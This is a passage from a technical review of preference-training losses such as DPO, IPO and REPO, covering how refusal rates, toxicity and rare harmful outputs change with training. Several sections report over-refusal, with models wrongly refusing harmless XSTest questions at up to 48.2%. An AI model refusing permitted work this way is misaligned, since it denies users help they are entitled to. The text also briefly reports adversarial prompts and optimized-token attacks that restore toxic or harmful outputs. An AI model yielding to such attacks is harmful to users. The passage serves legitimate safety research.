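Razin and colleagues tried three remedies with both DPO and IPO. They added an SFT term, kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores (those whose two answers the network represents least similarly), or replaced the pairs with human-labeled ones. The table shows the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability.

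| Training | DPO, Gemma | DPO, Llama | IPO, Gemma | IPO, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| All sampled pairs, with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 |
| Human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 |

Adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the training data raised refusal rates more, even though the chosen answers still lost probability. The log-probability of the chosen refusal is therefore a poor guide to how often a model refuses, since a drop is harmless if the probability moves to other refusals.

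IPO, which replaces the logistic link with a squared one, also made the models refuse less, and filtering again helped. IPO stops at a target gap, but the setting used here (τ = 0.01) sets that target at 50 log units, which leaves plenty of room for displacement. A smaller target might have limited the damage, though it would also have limited what the models could learn from good pairs.

The SFT term's weight was tuned separately for each model and loss to maximize the refusal rate on the training prompts. For DPO, the best weights were 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. If the term sums over tokens, the loss at the start of training pushed the chosen answer's probability up 3 times as strongly as it pushed the rejected answer's down for Llama, and 21 times as strongly for Gemma. The SFT term makes refusals more likely only when the chosen answer is a refusal. When neither answer is a refusal,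 it trains the model to comply.

Filtering left about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, so the filtered models also had far less training, which would have reduced the damage from bad pairs. But less training alone can't explain why refusals rose above their starting rate. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, which a developer could also select directly from the judge's labels. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when larger shares were kept.

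The human-labeled pairs always matched a refusal with a non-refusal, and training on them caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. But the answers in these pairs came from many models, and the learning rate was a fifth of that used for the sampled pairs, so the clearer contrast may not be the only reason for the improvement.

### Compliance against refusal

In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that training on pairs that contrast compliance with refusal made models safer than training on ordinary preference pairs, and that it increased the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the models' internal representations. Attacks tended to succeed less often on models with greater separation, but this correlation doesn't show that the separation made them safer.

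Their theory treats preference training as estimating how far apart the distributions of good and bad answers are. Different losses correspond to different measures of that distance. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) corresponds to total variation and BCO (binary classifier optimization) to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Haldar and colleagues add KLDO, which uses a standard formula for estimating the KL divergence. With r(y) = β log t, where t is again an output's probability divided by its reference probability, the loss is

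−average of r(w) + log( average of exp(r(l)) )

The averages run over all chosen and all rejected outputs. Every chosen output gets the same push throughout training. The total push on the rejected outputs is also fixed, but each output's share is proportional to exp(r(l)), so training concentrates on those that have lost the least probability. At β = 0.1, a rejected output that has lost 20 log units gets about a seventh of the push of one whose probability hasn't changed. DPO instead reduces the weight on both outputs in a pair as the pair's margin grows.

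Haldar and colleagues report that KLDO was competitive with DPO, KTO and BCO on tests of robustness and usefulness. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the link or the contrast function, because KTO and BCO learn from outputs individually labeled good or bad. Switching to them from DPO therefore changes both how outputs are compared and how strongly training raises or lowers each output's probability.

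### What a higher refusal rate can hide

Safety tests need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measured responses to both kinds before and after a DPO stage. The share of safe answers rose from 86.0% to 94.2% on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and from 96.0% to 97.0% on BeaverTails, a set of safety questions. But wrongful refusals also rose, from 8.2% to 19.3%, on XSTest, where harmless questions resemble harmful ones.

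The choice of pairs had a much larger effect on how often the model refused harmless questions. With pairs selected by standard sampling methods, the model reached 100% on safety but wrongly refused 48.2% of the harmless questions. Both versions used DPO, so the form of the loss can't explain the gap. A comparison based on refusals alone would have ranked the version with standard sampling higher.

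DPO can also reduce wrongful refusals. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning brought the wrongful refusal rate down to 11%, while the model still refused every harmful prompt. In each training pair, a refusal was marked as preferred over a compliant answer. But the refusals became much worse. Before DPO, 32% or 45% of responses to harmful prompts were high or medium quality, depending on the training data. Afterwards, 94% to 95% of refusals were low quality.

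The study attributes this to the loss being relative, since it rewards a gap between two answers rather than fluent Hausa. Likelihood displacement among the well-written refusals would produce the same pattern, and an SFT term on those refusals would be a natural remedy. But the comparison adds a DPO stage to a model that already had supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of more training.

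Average refusal rates can also make refusals look more dependable than they are. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO on 4,410 pairs to teach models that can operate software tools to refuse harmful requests that look harmless. It compared the average refusal rate with a strict rate, which counts a request as refused only if the model refuses it in every sample. After training, the average rate was 3.83 times the strict one, so an average of 40% would correspond to a strict rate of about 10%. The ratio was 4.1 before training, so DPO did little to make refusals more consistent.

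Preference training can weaken refusals even when its pairs have nothing to do with safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO to human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbot answers. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points overall, and by 15.5 points on the harmful questions in XSTest. In a version of the model whose pretraining had ended with safety-oriented data, refusals fell by 6.8 points overall. Both versions were trained with the same loss function and preference pairs, so earlier training accounts for the difference. The difference was modest but consistent over three random seeds.

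### Making toxic text look like ordinary text inside the model

A base model, which only continues text, can avoid harm without refusing if it learns not to continue with insults or threats. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) present a method for this, called REPO, in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. They argue that losses like DPO make toxic text less likely but leave intact the internal features that produce it.

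REPO trains on 24,576 pairs of continuations built from Wikipedia sentences. Each pair has one nontoxic and one toxic continuation of the same prompt. The model generates the nontoxic continuation by choosing the most likely token at each step. The toxic one comes from a procedure that steers the model toward toxicity, so it is not a typical sample from the model.

The method attaches a small network, the discriminator, to the language model's last layer before the output. At every token, the discriminator reads the model's internal representation and guesses whether it comes from a toxic or a nontoxic continuation. The discriminator learns to reduce its error, while the language model learns to increase it. The language model minimizes

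α × (KL divergence from the reference model on nontoxic text) − (1 − α) × (discriminator's error)

The first term keeps the model's predictions on nontoxic text close to what they were. The second term makes the representations of toxic text resemble those of nontoxic text. Since the output layer computes the logits directly from these representations, matching representations would give matching next-token probabilities.

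REPO's loss has no margin, link function or contrast function, and it doesn't include the probability of the toxic text. After a toxic continuation has begun, DPO only lowers the probability of the rejected words, while REPO trains the model to move its representations toward those it uses for ordinary text. REPO raised GPT-2 Small's perplexity on the toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8, so the geometric mean token probability fell from 5.5% to 1.4%.

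In an ablation by Sepahvand and colleagues, training GPT-2 Small with only the ordinary supervised loss on nontoxic continuations reduced toxicity slightly. The model's average toxicity score on prompts meant to provoke toxic text fell from 0.51 to 0.45, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 28 to 46. REPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.19 and left perplexity at 28. The ablation did not test the effect of the supervised loss when combined with a push against toxic text, as in CPO or ORPO.

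### Removed, or only made unlikely?

Sepahvand and colleagues tested whether toxicity was gone or merely suppressed by briefly retraining the models on ten toxic examples or on nontoxic ones, and by separately testing the unmodified models with adversarial prompts. The table gives average toxicity scores on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. NPO (negative preference optimization) resembles DPO but leaves the chosen output out of the margin, and here it also includes a supervised loss on nontoxic text.

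| Test | REPO, GPT-2 Medium | DPO, GPT-2 Medium | NPO, GPT-2 Medium | REPO, Gemma-2B | DPO, Gemma-2B | NPO, Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After detoxification | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.215 | 0.244 | 0.439 |
| Retrained on toxic text | 0.294 | 0.357 | 0.377 | 0.257 | 0.304 | 0.461 |
| Retrained on nontoxic text | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.304 | 0.453 |
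| Adversarial prompts | 0.208 | 0.660 | 0.347 | 0.217 | 0.269 | 0.472 |

On ordinary prompts, DPO reduced toxicity almost as much as REPO. The difference became much larger when the researchers tried to restore the toxic behavior. With adversarial prompts, GPT-2 Medium trained with DPO scored higher for toxicity than the original model had on the ordinary prompts, while the REPO version's score barely changed. Since these prompts don't change the model's parameters, the DPO version must have still been able to write toxic text after training.

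Retraining on toxic text is weaker evidence, because it can teach toxicity as well as recover it. Circuit breakers, another method in the comparison, lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score to 0.332, but retraining on toxic text raised it to 0.678, above the original model's score. Nontoxic text can't teach toxicity in the same way, so the result for Gemma-2B under DPO is more informative. Retraining on nontoxic text raised its score from 0.244 to 0.304, as much as retraining on toxic text did.

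Any adjustment that makes the toxic continuation unlikely after the training prompts will reduce a loss on output probabilities, even a small shift that leaves the features for toxic text usable in other contexts. In an example prompt, Sepahvand and colleagues found that DPO and NPO made small changes spread over many layers and tokens, while REPO made larger changes concentrated in later layers, at the toxic words.

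Part of REPO's advantage may come from stronger training. For both models in the table, REPO's learning rate was five times DPO's, and it changed the parameters much more. Sepahvand and colleagues cite evidence that larger parameter changes make a removed behavior harder to restore by retraining. They used DPO's usual settings, with β at 0.5 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.2 for Gemma-2B. A DPO run that changed the parameters as much as REPO did would show how much of the difference arises because REPO works on representations. On Gemma-2B, NPO's learning rate and β also differed from DPO's, so the comparison between those two methods has the same weakness.

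REPO's extra changes did little harm to general ability. Gemma-2B scored 42.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after either REPO or DPO, compared with 41.8% for the original model. But all the toxicity scores come from one automated detector, Perspective API, which estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic. An average score of 0.2 could come from a few very toxic continuations or many mildly unpleasant ones, so it doesn't show how often a user would encounter toxic text.

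The results don't show that REPO erased toxicity completely. Fooling a small discriminator doesn't prove that the information is gone, and on GPT-2 Small, toxicity fell further with a two-layer discriminator than with a one-layer one. A separate test altered the models' internal activations to undo the effect of detoxification. It raised GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score to 0.308 under REPO and 0.315 under DPO, but left Gemma-2B's scores almost unchanged, at 0.217 under REPO and 0.248 under DPO.

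## Why can rare unwanted outputs survive training under any of these losses?

A pairwise loss directly adjusts the probabilities of only the outputs in its training pairs, and those pairs may not contain a rare behavior. Sepahvand and colleagues had toxic text to train against because they steered a model into writing it. A developer who samples pairs from an ordinary model gets mostly ordinary answers, and a behavior missing from those pairs can change only as a side effect of training on other outputs.

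### How often does a rare behavior enter the pairs?

Suppose a model shows an unwanted behavior once in 10,000 answers. A developer who samples 20,000 answers to build 10,000 on-policy pairs will find two examples on average. The chance of finding none is (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 13.5%. The developer would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the rate is one in a million, there is a 98% chance that 20,000 samples contain no examples.

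Labeling mistakes matter more with so few examples. If the judge overlooks the problem in one of two examples and marks that response as chosen, the two pairs push the behavior in opposite directions.

Sampling new pairs from the improved model helps less each time, because the model produces the unwanted output less often. With fresh on-policy pairs at every step and a constant link weight, the push on an output's log-probability is proportional to its probability p, so 1/p grows by about the same amount at every step. Halving p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 therefore takes 100 times as many steps as halving it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

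Off-policy pairs avoid the shortage. People or another model can write examples of the behavior, and the developer decides how many pairs include one. But training then lowers the probability of text the model was already unlikely to write, which can cause the squeezing effect. The examples may also differ from the model's own version of the behavior.

### Frequency times weight

Over a whole dataset, the direct push on a rejected output is

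share of pairs that contain it × link weight × contrast weight

Kim and colleagues derive the corresponding product for DPO in their study of sampling quality. If we ignore overlap with other outputs, one step changes an output's score in proportion to the product of its frequency in the data, its squared gradient length, and the gap between its actual and model-implied win rates. For an output that always loses, the size of this gap is DPO's average link weight. If the output isn't in the data, its frequency is zero, so the product is zero.

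The table shows frequency times contrast weight when each text counts as a single token, as in the five-output example. In the on-policy columns, the frequency is p.

| Contrast function | Contrast weight | On-policy, p = 1/100 | On-policy, p = 1/10,000 | In 1% of pairs, p = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | p | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Log-probability | 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 |
| Log odds | 1/(1 − p) | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 |
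| Inverse probability | 1/p | 1 | 1 | 100 |

With an inverse-probability loss, the weight on an unwanted output grows exactly as fast as its frequency shrinks, so the loss makes up for the output's rarity in on-policy data, but only on average. At p = 1/10,000, a dataset of 20,000 samples will contain the output about twice, and 13.5% of such datasets won't contain it at all. Each appearance produces a push 10,000 times the size of a log-probability push. Many training runs also cap the length of each gradient, which would cut off most of a push that large.

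The link weight can also cancel the extra weight, as it does in AlphaPO at a large α. With a logistic link and β = 1, a rejected output at p = 1/10,000 adds 10,000 to the margin, which makes the link weight effectively zero. Length normalization removes most of the extra weight for long texts. If a 100-token answer has probability 0.9 at every token, its contrast weight in AlphaPO at α = 0.25 is only 3% higher than under plain log-probability.

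A contrast that favors rare outputs can therefore help when the data contain enough examples and the link weight stays well above zero, but it can't make up for missing examples. Under plain log-probability, putting the behavior in 1% of the pairs gives it 100 times the push it gets from on-policy pairs, without relying on a few very large updates.

### What the loss leaves undecided

The loss also doesn't determine the final probabilities of outputs missing from the pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that a model that minimizes the DPO loss still minimizes it after any redistribution of probability among outputs outside the data, and after multiplying the probabilities of all outputs in the data by a common factor.

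In the five-output example, only A and B are in the data, and E rewords the insult in B. Suppose training has made A 1,000 times as likely as B, with A at 0.30 and B at 0.0003. The remaining 0.6997 could all be on C, a harmless answer, or all on E. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, although one model writes the insult 70% of the time and the other almost never. The same is true of the IPO loss. Real training starts from the reference model and moves gradually, so it is unlikely to end up at such an extreme, but the loss does not rule it out.

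### How sampling changes the optimum

For outputs that do appear, the way developers sample the pairs can change the result even with unlimited data. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a model that can assign any probability to each output. Both outputs in a pair come from the same sampling distribution. The IPO optimum is then

p_opt(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(v(y)/τ) / Z

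where v(y) is the chance that raters prefer y to an output drawn from the sampling distribution. How far IPO suppresses an unwanted output thus depends on its opponents.

Suppose raters prefer a good answer to an unwanted one 95% of the time, and the unwanted one to gibberish 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they then prefer the good answer to gibberish 99.4% of the time. Suppose also that the unwanted answer is rare in the data and that τ = 0.1. If 90% of the sampled answers are good and the rest are gibberish, IPO divides the ratio of the unwanted answer's probability to the good one's by 63. If 90% are gibberish and the rest are good, it divides the ratio by only 3.7, because the unwanted answer wins most of its comparisons.

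DPO's optimum doesn't change with sampling in this example. At β = 1, it lowers the unwanted answer's probability relative to the good one's by a factor of 19 in both cases. But Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum is the same for every sampling distribution only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and they think real raters' preferences almost never do.

In their formula for the DPO gradient, an output's own frequency multiplies the entire entry for that output, so it cancels when the gradient is zero. Rarity therefore slows the approach to the optimum but, as long as the output appears at all, doesn't change the condition that makes its entry zero.

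The analysis also covers repeated rounds, in which each trained model supplies some of the next round's samples and becomes part of that round's reference. If raters rank the outputs consistently and the reference is always the latest model, all the probability eventually goes to the top-ranked output. This eliminates unwanted outputs along with every other good answer. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the probabilities can keep oscillating, so an output suppressed in one round can return in a later one. These results assume exact win rates for every output, but a real training run has only estimates, and has none for outputs that were never sampled.

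### Searching for bad outputs during training

Instead of waiting for a bad output to appear by chance, a developer can train a second model to find it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, add such a search to reinforcement learning. Their method, RePULSe, draws outputs from a target distribution that favors low rewards:

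target(y) = p(y) × exp(−c × r(y)) / Z

The factor p(y) keeps the search on outputs the current model might write, and c sets how strongly the search favors low rewards. Suppose a bad output has probability 1/10,000 and a reward 2 points below that of every other output. At c = 5, the bad output makes up 69% of the target distribution.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so Zhao and colleagues train a second language model, the proposal, to approximate it. They reweight the proposal's samples to correct for the remaining difference. The proposal's training objective penalizes it for missing any region of the target, because the aim is to find many kinds of bad output. The main model's parameters then move in the direction

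average of (r(y) − b) ∇log p(y) over its own samples − α × average of ∇log p(y) over target samples

Here b is the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. The subtracted term lowers the probability of the bad outputs, and α sets its strength. Zhao and colleagues considered an unlikelihood penalty, −log(1 − p) for each token, but expected it to do worse on rare bad outputs. Its weight relative to a log-probability penalty is p/(1 − p), which is close to zero for rare tokens.

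In a small test of RePULSe, DistilGPT2 was trained to complete "This man is a" with two tokens, so that the exact probability of a list of swear words could be calculated. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe reduced it much further at nearly the same average reward. But without a KL penalty, the typical outputs had become phrases such as "member member", so the similar rewards don't show that the model still wrote well. With a strong KL penalty, the outputs were more natural, and RePULSe still had the better tradeoff between average reward and the probability of swear words.

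The larger experiments used about 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, and two chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for the smaller model, on a scale of roughly −7 to 7, or below −7 for the larger one, on a scale of roughly −10 to 10. On held-out prompts, RePULSe produced bad outputs less often at a given average return (reward minus the KL penalty), even though it made half as many updates to the main model because each step also needed samples from the proposal.

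The best values of α were usually between 0.1 and 0.2, within a tested range of 0.003 to 1. Higher values reduced average return too much, and lower values suppressed bad outputs too little. With a KL penalty, the model with the highest return still gives bad outputs some probability, so suppressing them further lowers return. At the penalty strength used for the larger model, the highest-return model reduces an output's probability relative to one with a reward 10 points higher by a factor of only about 150.

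Zhao and colleagues also attacked the models by adding ten optimized tokens to each of ten harmful prompts and sampling 1,000 answers per prompt. Fewer attacks produced a bad output with RePULSe than with the baselines, though ten prompts is a small test. None of the baselines used a preference loss, so the experiments don't compare RePULSe with DPO.

Zhao and colleagues used the same reward model to guide training and to determine which outputs counted as bad, so both steps would miss harmful text that it scored highly. They also expect the proposal to work poorly when the starting model seldom writes bad outputs, because the proposal then has little to learn from. When they weakened the KL penalty, RePULSe performed much worse than baselines that had twice as many updates.

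### Where should rejected outputs come from?

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* found that, for code and math, training a model against smaller models' mistakes worked better than training it against its own. It used DPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, with correct answers from a stronger model as the chosen outputs, and varied only the source of the incorrect answers. On code, all 18 configurations that used smaller models' incorrect answers beat training on the model's own.

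Increasing the share of rejected answers generated by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 0% to 100% raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 59.73% to 63.28%. In another test, the researchers took eight candidates per prompt from a single source and selected answers that were either less or more likely under the reference model, matching them on length and share of tests passed. The less likely answers gave a success rate of 63.14%, compared with 61.88% for the more likely ones.

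From the squeezing effect alone, we would expect less likely rejected outputs to do more harm. The researchers' explanation is that a model's own failures are often near misses, which share most of their content with the correct answer and leave little useful contrast. Gradient overlap would then make it harmful to push down near misses, even though they are more likely.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives less importance to the rejected answers and argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. If β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the ideal DPO result is the distribution of the chosen answers. An unwanted behavior that appears in one chosen answer in 5,000 would then remain at the same rate in the trained model's answers.

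These findings concern general quality or failures that occur in over a third of answers. To remove a specific behavior, a developer needs rejected outputs that show it, so a smaller model's mistakes help only if they include that behavior. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* also cites evidence that safety pairs built from several models' answers can teach superficial shortcuts. For instance, a model might learn to tell the sources apart by style.

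### Variants that never appear in training

Even good preference pairs cover only a few phrasings of a behavior. If an insult has 1,000 equally likely phrasings and training removes only the two in the pairs, its total rate falls by 0.2%, so nearly all the suppression has to come from generalization to the other phrasings.

Training against rejected outputs does generalize somewhat. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, rejected code reassigned to unrelated prompts still produced better models than meaningless text of the same length, by up to 1.28 percentage points. With the code's tokens shuffled, the advantage was still as much as 0.73 points. Part of the training effect therefore acts on features that many texts share, though acceptable outputs could share them too.

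A model can fit the preference pairs and still produce the unwanted outputs. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to train a small Brazilian Portuguese model with DPO, using on-policy and off-policy pairs. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests when it generated text freely. The paper warns against treating a good training margin or accuracy as success. A small test could expose this failure because compliance was common, but it could miss a rare behavior that survived training.

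*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary rewording of a request, without trying to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### What a clean test can show

If a test of n independent samples contains no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with it at 95% confidence is about 3/n. After 20,000 samples without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700. At that rate, a model that answers a million similar prompts a day would fail about 150 times. If the judge catches only half the failures, the limit rises to about 1 in 3,300.

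Tests of this size are also poor at comparing losses. Suppose one loss leaves a behavior at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. With 20,000 samples from each model, the first model produces no more failures than the second about 19% of the time. Most preference-tuning experiments use far smaller tests, so they can't show which loss suppresses rare outputs best.

Angell and colleagues showed that testing a model with few samples can miss many harmful outputs. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

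The automated judge may have flagged some of these answers by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would cause about 63% of requests to be flagged. Olmo's lower figure suggests an error rate of at most about 1 in 50,000, if the judge is equally accurate for both models. In that case, most of the Llama result is real. The models had different safety training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of any particular loss.

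Showing that an unwanted output occurs less than once in a million samples takes about 3 million samples without it. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by sampling from a version of the model steered toward harmful answers. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

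Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the change that training made to the model. For each next token, they compute

log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − log Z

Here α = −1 gives the trained model, α = 0 gives the model before training, and a positive α moves the model past that starting point in the direction opposite to training. The method estimates the trained model's failure rate by extrapolating from values of α where failures are common. One test case was a model fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of secret tokens. Two thousand samples typically contained no failures either before or after fine-tuning, and direct sampling needed a few hundred thousand to show that training had helped. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed, which was enough for an estimate.

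Across 41 targets, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the method worked down to rates of about 1 in 100,000. It suits preference training because a developer who has just run DPO already has the two models it needs. It is less reliable when failures take several forms, since the amplified model may not produce all of them.

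## Does the choice of loss still matter after tuning?

When researchers tune each loss separately, they usually find small differences on ordinary measures of answer quality, and changing the pairs or the training recipe often has a larger effect. But these comparisons tune for and measure average quality, which is a poor guide to how often a model still produces rare, unwanted outputs.

### Six links, similar peaks

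Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with all six links, trying many values of β for each. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth to compare each model's summaries with those of a fixed opponent. As training increased a model's KL divergence from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell. This curve looked much the same for every link, with a similar peak at a similar divergence.

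The best β was about 1 for the squared and squared hinge links and about 10 for the other four, so comparing them all at one shared β would have favored some links only because of scale. With the logistic link, a β of 0.01 easily carried the model past the peak, while a β of 100 kept it too close to its starting point to do well. In a second test, where PaLM-2 judged 2,000 summaries, the links again performed about equally, and choosing β well mattered more than choosing the link.

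Some evidence, however, suggests that the choice of loss still matters after tuning. *RainbowPO* searched separately for the best settings of DPO and IPO on chat data, and DPO's logistic link still beat IPO's squared one on AlpacaEval 2.

### Odds, ratios and separate penalties

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) also varied the contrast function in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared four losses that use a margin with four that penalize the chosen and rejected outputs separately. In the main chat experiments, they trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on a chat dataset and then with preference training on UltraFeedback. For most losses, they tried at least six values of β and several learning rates.

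To compare ORPO fairly, they removed its SFT term and added a β parameter. In a preliminary test with Llama 3.1 8B, this version reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. With the SFT term, ORPO scored 14.8% starting from the base model and 13.4% starting from the fine-tuned one. Moving supervised fine-tuning into its own stage thus mattered far more than the choice between odds and ratios. The original ORPO did best with the largest preference weight they tried, so a weaker SFT term might have narrowed the gap.

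The table shows the main results for Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which an AI judge evaluates responses to difficult prompts. The 95% intervals extend about 1.5 to 2 points either way.

| Loss | Score | Form | Best β | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | ratio to reference | margin | 0.003 | 19.0 |
| IPO | ratio to reference | margin | 0.001 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | log-probability per token | margin | 1.0 | 21.5 |
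| ORPO | log odds | margin | 0.5 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | ratio to reference | separate | 0.003 | 17.3 |
| NCA | ratio to reference | separate | 0.0003 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | ratio to reference | separate | 0.0003 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | log odds | separate | 0.1 | 13.5 |

All four margin losses beat all four separate-penalty losses. Of the 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, only this one gives so large a difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The choice of score made no consistent difference. The closest comparison of logarithms with odds is between SimPO and ORPO, which both normalize by length and use no reference model. They differ by only 0.6 points.

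The advantage of a margin also appeared on Mistral 7B, but not in every experiment. On the easier TL;DR summaries, models trained with seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons. On UltraFeedback, a 3-billion-parameter model gave mixed results.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that separate penalties waste some of a model's capacity. A loss with separate penalties can fall when the scores of all answers to a prompt shift together, without any change in their order. A shared shift doesn't lower a margin loss, which leaves more capacity for correcting pairs in the wrong order. But because a shared shift doesn't raise a margin loss either, likelihood displacement can occur. Cal-DPO kept chosen outputs likely in Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, yet here it scored almost 4 points below DPO. Evidently, a loss can keep chosen text likely without producing better answers.

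### What tuning does to β

The best values of β in the table differ by a factor of more than 300 between DPO and SimPO, mostly because SimPO normalizes by length. For a 300-token answer, separate searches for the three losses gave nearly the same contrast weight: 0.0033 (1/300) for SimPO, 0.0033 for ORPO if q is 0.5, and 0.003 for DPO.

Tuning also made DPO's logistic link and IPO's squared link more alike. At a β of 0.003, DPO keeps 85% of its starting link weight after the gap between two outputs has grown by 100 log units. At a β of 0.001, IPO's target gap is 500 log units, so it keeps 80% of its starting weight at a gap of 100. Both losses therefore give most pairs an almost constant weight. In theory, the logistic link's weight fades as the gap grows, while the squared link's weight changes sign once the gap passes its target, but this difference has little effect at these settings.

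### Twenty variants on math problems

In a larger comparison, the ranking of losses changed with model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 DPO variants, five times each, and tested it on the GSM8K math problems. DPO averaged 49.8%. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first, at 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%.

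Li used a β of 0.1 for every loss and a target margin γ of 0.5 for SimPO. At these values, SimPO's link weight falls to one half only when the chosen output's tokens are, on average, 148 times as likely as the rejected one's. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a ratio of γ to β at which 1.6 times is enough. SimPO's poor result may therefore come from an extreme target rather than a flaw in the formula, but that doesn't explain why the same target worked at 7 billion parameters.

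The study also can't rule out moderate differences between losses. ORPO averaged 53.9%, four points above DPO, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. Li estimates that the choice of loss changes scores by about 1 point and model size by about 50, but part of the size effect comes from answer formatting. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the grader required the exact answer format and 62.9% when it didn't.

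The differences between methods nearly disappeared outside the training task. Five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a harder set of problems.

### When two formulas rank outputs alike

Some losses that look different use the same score. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) reduces 25 of 33 methods to a score for each output, a weight for each prompt and a link function. Ten of those 25 have the same form as DPO.

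The worked example is SPPO, which comes from game theory. Gaikwad writes its margin as

β log p(w) − β log p(l) − β log p_ref(w) + β log p_ref(l)

Collecting the terms for each output gives β log(p(w)/p_ref(w)) − β log(p(l)/p_ref(l)), which is DPO's margin. The algebra is correct, but SPPO's training loss penalizes each output's distance from its own target, so it doesn't depend on this margin alone. Suppose the targets for the two log-ratios are 1 and −1, and compare log-ratios of 1 and −1 with log-ratios of 0 and −2. Both pairs have a margin of 2β, so DPO's loss is the same for each, but SPPO's squared penalties add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

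GRPO, by contrast, doesn't reduce to DPO, because its treatment of a pair depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose two answers, a and b, have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. If they form a group by themselves, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so their normalized scores are 1 and −1, and the gap is 2. Adding two answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 shrinks the gap to about 0.9 and makes b's score positive, so GRPO raises the probability of b instead of lowering it.

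Losses are equivalent in this sense when they order outputs the same way, but Gaikwad notes that they can still have different gradients. SimPO and ORPO fall into the same class because log-probability and log odds both rise with q. But in the five-output example, C ended up with quite different probabilities under these two contrast functions, even though B fell to the same level.

### Which differences are structural?

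Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, remove the link, β and length normalization from each loss, along with any separate SFT term, and compare what remains. CPO's margin is then log(p(w)/p(l)), and the other losses add something to it:

| Loss | Added to log(p(w)/p(l)) |
|---|---|
| DPO | minus the same log-ratio under the reference model |
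| SimPO | minus a log-ratio under an imagined reference model, which stands in for γ |
| ORPO | minus log((1 − p(w))/(1 − p(l))) |
| DPOP | DPO's term, plus the chosen output's log-ratio to the reference a second time |

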